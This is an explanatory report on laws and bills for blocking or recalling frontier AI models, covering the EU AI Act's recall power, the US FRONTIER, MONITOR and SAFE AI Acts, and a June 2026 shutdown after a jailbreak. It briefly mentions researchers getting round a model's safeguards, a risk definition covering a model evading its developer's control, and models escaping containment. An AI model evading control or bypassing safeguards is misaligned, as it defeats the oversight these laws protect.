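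Article 20 lets the administration have other bodies take "technical measures" against foreign services that break the rules. China's national internet filter blocks ChatGPT and similar sites. The government does not usually announce such a block, notify the company or say how to end it. The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic also choose not to offer their models in mainland China.

People in China can still reach these models through VPNs and resellers, though they can be fined for unauthorised VPN use. Anthropic's complaints about distillation by Chinese laboratories suggest that well-organised users gain access on a large scale.

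### The EU's power to recall a model

Of the laws discussed so far, only the EU's AI Act specifically provides for withdrawing a general-purpose AI model. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and exercises it through its AI Office. National regulators such as the Garante keep their own powers under the GDPR.

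The Act sets out several steps, though the Commission may not need all of them:

1. The Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can also do this to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can demand access through an API or even to source code.
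3. The Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers adequate safeguards at this stage, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. The Commission requests a measure. Ignoring the request can cost the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 lets the Commission demand safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the only condition it sets for a recall, the Commission's strongest power, is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". EU law requires every such measure to be proportionate, so a court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall.

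Developers have clearer procedural rights, which Article 94 of the Act takes from the EU's product safety rules. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond before taking it. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision and to suspend it in the meantime. In June 2026, Anthropic got 90 minutes' warning and no written account of the jailbreak. The Commission might well have claimed urgency over a similar report, but it would still have had to give the company its reasons and a hearing.

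The Commission does not seem to have used the power so far. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply with the Act. If the Commission ordered a recall, the developer of a hosted model could block users in the EU, but some would use a VPN to get around the block, as Italians did in 2023. A recall could not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

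## Proposed laws that would let the US government block a model

No US law expressly gives officials a power like the European Commission's to recall a model. Amodei argued for creating one in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the export control order. He compared frontier models with aircraft, which need Federal Aviation Administration approval, and wrote that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed", so the power would also cover models already in use.

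### Amodei's proposal

Under Amodei's plan, a qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over the AI, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a model only because of these dangers. The law would also have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", a protection Anthropic itself would soon need, but Amodei's essay does not explain how.

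Until 2026 Anthropic mainly supported laws that make developers publish their safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Amodei had feared that if Congress wrote stricter rules before the real dangers were visible, the rules would miss them. Anthropic had run into this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. With a fixed list of requirements, he wrote, a company can easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that hardly matter. Mythos Preview convinced him that the cyber danger had become concrete enough to regulate.

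Anthropic's legislative framework, summarized in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would cover models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic also said Congress should not override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as this framework.

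Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) described these ideas as far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By December, members of Congress had made three major proposals that included a power to block a model.

### The FRONTIER Act

The oldest of the three began as the Great American AI Act, a draft that Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released in early June. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought it was the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but that it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

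Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four other members from both parties introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would have overridden fewer state laws than the draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would have taken precedence over new state rules on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly left states to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

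The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, ten times Anthropic's threshold. It puts the heaviest duties on "very large" developers, which over three years have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. An independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department has to assess whether such a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. These organisations have a reason not to be lenient, because one can lose its licence if the models it verified prove inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

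The department can also suspend a model's development or deployment. The trigger appears to be an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the July text defines as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone develop a biological or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

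The department would only need to show a material risk of such an incident, which is much less than showing that one is likely. Any risk that exists today is "present", so the word "imminent" may add very little.

Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the main Republican sponsor of the earlier version, has not formally joined the new one so far.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

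Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with Trahan's revised bill. Each bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

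| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a block | A dangerous model; in the July text, apparently an imminent catastrophic risk | Lack of approval | Failure to meet government safety standards, or a serious and immediate danger |
| Who supplies the evidence | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
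| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce secretary |
| When it applies | Suspension of development or deployment (July text) | Before release | Before internal or public use, with emergency orders to halt a model |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

Of the three, Hashim and colleagues call only MONITOR a full licensing regime. It keeps a model off the market until someone approves it, so an official can block the model by doing nothing, whereas under FRONTIER an official has to act to stop it and presumably has to say why. This difference matters most when officials are slow or undecided.

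Schiff had been moving towards such a bill for some months. In September, he called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted the law to require them at every company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. It would have government evaluators test a model before even the developer's own staff use it, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep people meaningfully involved in oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research, which neither of the other two bills addresses directly.

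SAFE's weak point is its timetable. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. For up to 18 months, the secretary might therefore be able to halt a model before the department has written the standards for judging it. This is uncomfortably close to what happened in June, except that the secretary would have clear authority. The sponsors could solve this by putting a temporary standard of proof in the statute.

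### Broader and narrower bills

The broadest proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Congress would ban these systems as a class in advance, so officials would not weigh each model's risks, but there would still be disputes about whether a particular model has a listed trait. The magazine Reason argued in November that the ban would criminalise today's AI.

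The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, responds more directly to the June order. Lieu's office complained that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of AI systems that it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. That would supply the missing legal basis. But if the final wording requires only that a system be capable of such harm, the department could shut down nearly any frontier model.

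A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the Department of Energy review the most powerful AI models. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes the review as mandatory, with fines of at least $1 million a day for developers that don't comply.

### The company's reply and the courts

The sponsors have said much more about how the government would stop a model than about how a developer could object. The Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" without describing any steps. The July FRONTIER text is more specific about rules than about orders. It would require the department to give public notice and take comments before issuing regulations, which export law did not require.

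If a statute has no provision for court review, a developer could normally still challenge a final order under the Administrative Procedure Act. Anthropic mostly lacked that option in June because of the exemption in export law. A new blocking power without such an exemption would therefore improve a company's position.

Notice is harder to guarantee, because officials can postpone it in an emergency and will usually say there is one. Hegseth claimed an emergency, and the D.C. Circuit accepted his claim. A law would protect developers better if it set a fixed deadline for a hearing after the order and made the order lapse if the government missed that deadline.

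Schiff has particular reason to write such a rule into his MONITOR bill, because in August his office published the senators' letter asking the administration how a developer could present evidence and appeal.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would give developers far more protection than Anthropic had asked for in June. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and show an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model.

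*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that to block a model, the department would have to make its own detailed case to a judge, separate from anything an independent evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

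Anthropic probably wanted this because three weeks earlier it had lost in court in Washington, before judges who gave the Pentagon "more deference" on national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone.

AI safety advocates attacked the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said it made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it on sale. This objection is slightly overstated, because the government's case would centre on the danger and no judge could overlook it. Still, it is strange to require a judge who has just found an imminent catastrophic risk to consider the developer's losses.

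The criticism of the evaluators is stronger, because they could certify themselves and the department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, who had criticised the Great American AI Act, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The July FRONTIER Act guards against this by requiring evaluators to hold a licence, which they can lose if they are careless.

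The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's position in June that Congress should override state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. That framework called on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators.

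Hashim does say that the draft has better provisions on company security than FRONTIER, and that it includes ways to handle models that escape containment and the risks of automated AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other complaints. As reported, he did not offer to drop the court procedure, the part of the draft best justified by Anthropic's experience.

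### The June facts under two of these texts

If the July FRONTIER Act had been in force when Amazon's chief executive called the Treasury secretary on 11 June, the Commerce Department probably could not have suspended Fable 5 without finding a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage in one incident.

Amazon's demonstration could hardly have shown that by itself, because it used known flaws and flaws its researchers had planted. The planted flaws endangered nobody. The July text excludes risks from information that anyone can get in a similar form elsewhere, and this exclusion would cover much of what the model revealed about the known flaws.

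Anthropic's best evidence was its finding that weaker models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, could do the same things. That evidence would not have qualified under the bill's exclusion, which counts only sources "other than a foundation model". Anthropic would have had to rely on a different clause, which covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". The drafters probably did not intend the two clauses to treat other models differently, and they could easily clarify this.

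The government would have done better to argue that the jailbreak might give users access to Mythos 5's ability to write working exploits. A successful attack on a bank or power grid could cost more than $1 billion. The department would still have needed evidence that the jailbreak gave access to that ability, and it has never published any. Its worry about Chinese access would not have been a separate ground, because the July definition of catastrophic risk does not depend on who is using the model. Anthropic also would not have had to work out which users were foreign.

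Under Anthropic's draft, Fable 5 would have stayed online that Friday evening unless a judge ordered otherwise. The department would have had to make its case in a petition, and Anthropic could have responded with its comparison tests. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost. But if officials were right about the danger, attackers would have had the model until the judge ruled. Federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day, but Anthropic's request for an injunction against the Pentagon took 17 days.

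Either text would have required a separate finding or petition for Mythos 5, because its users already had access to it without most of the cyber safeguards.

Approval before release might not have prevented the dispute. The US and British governments had helped test Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, so officials might well have approved it. Amazon's researchers got around a safeguard within two days. Any licensing law therefore needs a fair way to suspend an approval when someone finds a problem later.

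### The case against any licensing power

Some critics think Congress should not create a licensing power at all. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that an established company uses regulation to keep out competitors. It quotes the technologist Arnaud Bertrand's summary of Amodei's position: "please, dear legislators, ban my competition." It argues that only rich companies could afford the tests, and that restrictions on open-weight models would hurt small firms that cannot pay to train their own.

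The size thresholds partly address this concern. A start-up that spends $50 million on AI would have no obligations under Anthropic's framework unless it also earned more than $500 million from AI, and the July FRONTIER Act requires outside assessments only for a few very large companies. But the concern about open models remains. That bill lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, and a small firm that builds on a large developer's open model would lose out if the developer decided not to publish it. The government could also block an American open model while Chinese alternatives remained available for download.

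Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Opponents of licensing can also argue that officials would tend to be too cautious, because they would be blamed for a disaster but not for a useful product that never appeared. Regulators would be judging AI models mostly by predictions, without the decades of crashes that aircraft regulators can learn from.

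OpenAI supported such controls before Anthropic did. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models some years ago, before American politics turned against regulation. The two leading developers probably supported these controls partly because they take the risks seriously and partly because they expect to cope with the rules better than their rivals.

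Supporters of a statute reply that the administration's voluntary review already works like licensing, and Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalise it. Supporters argue that if officials are going to hold models back anyway, developers are better off with written criteria, a deadline and a judge. This is a good argument only if the written procedure replaces the informal one. If Congress creates a new power but leaves export law as it is, a commerce secretary who cannot meet the new standard might send another "is informed" letter. A bill could prevent this by making its own procedure the only way to take a model off the market for safety reasons.

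### Where the bills stand

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte, Trahan | Introduced 23 July |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Put forward without Obernolte; not enacted |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Announced for introduction 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Discussion draft |
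| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Introduced in July |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley, Blumenthal | Sent to a Senate committee in September 2025 |
| Anthropic's draft | None | Circulated to lawmakers |

Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That same week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*), and overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

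Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. Meanwhile, the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
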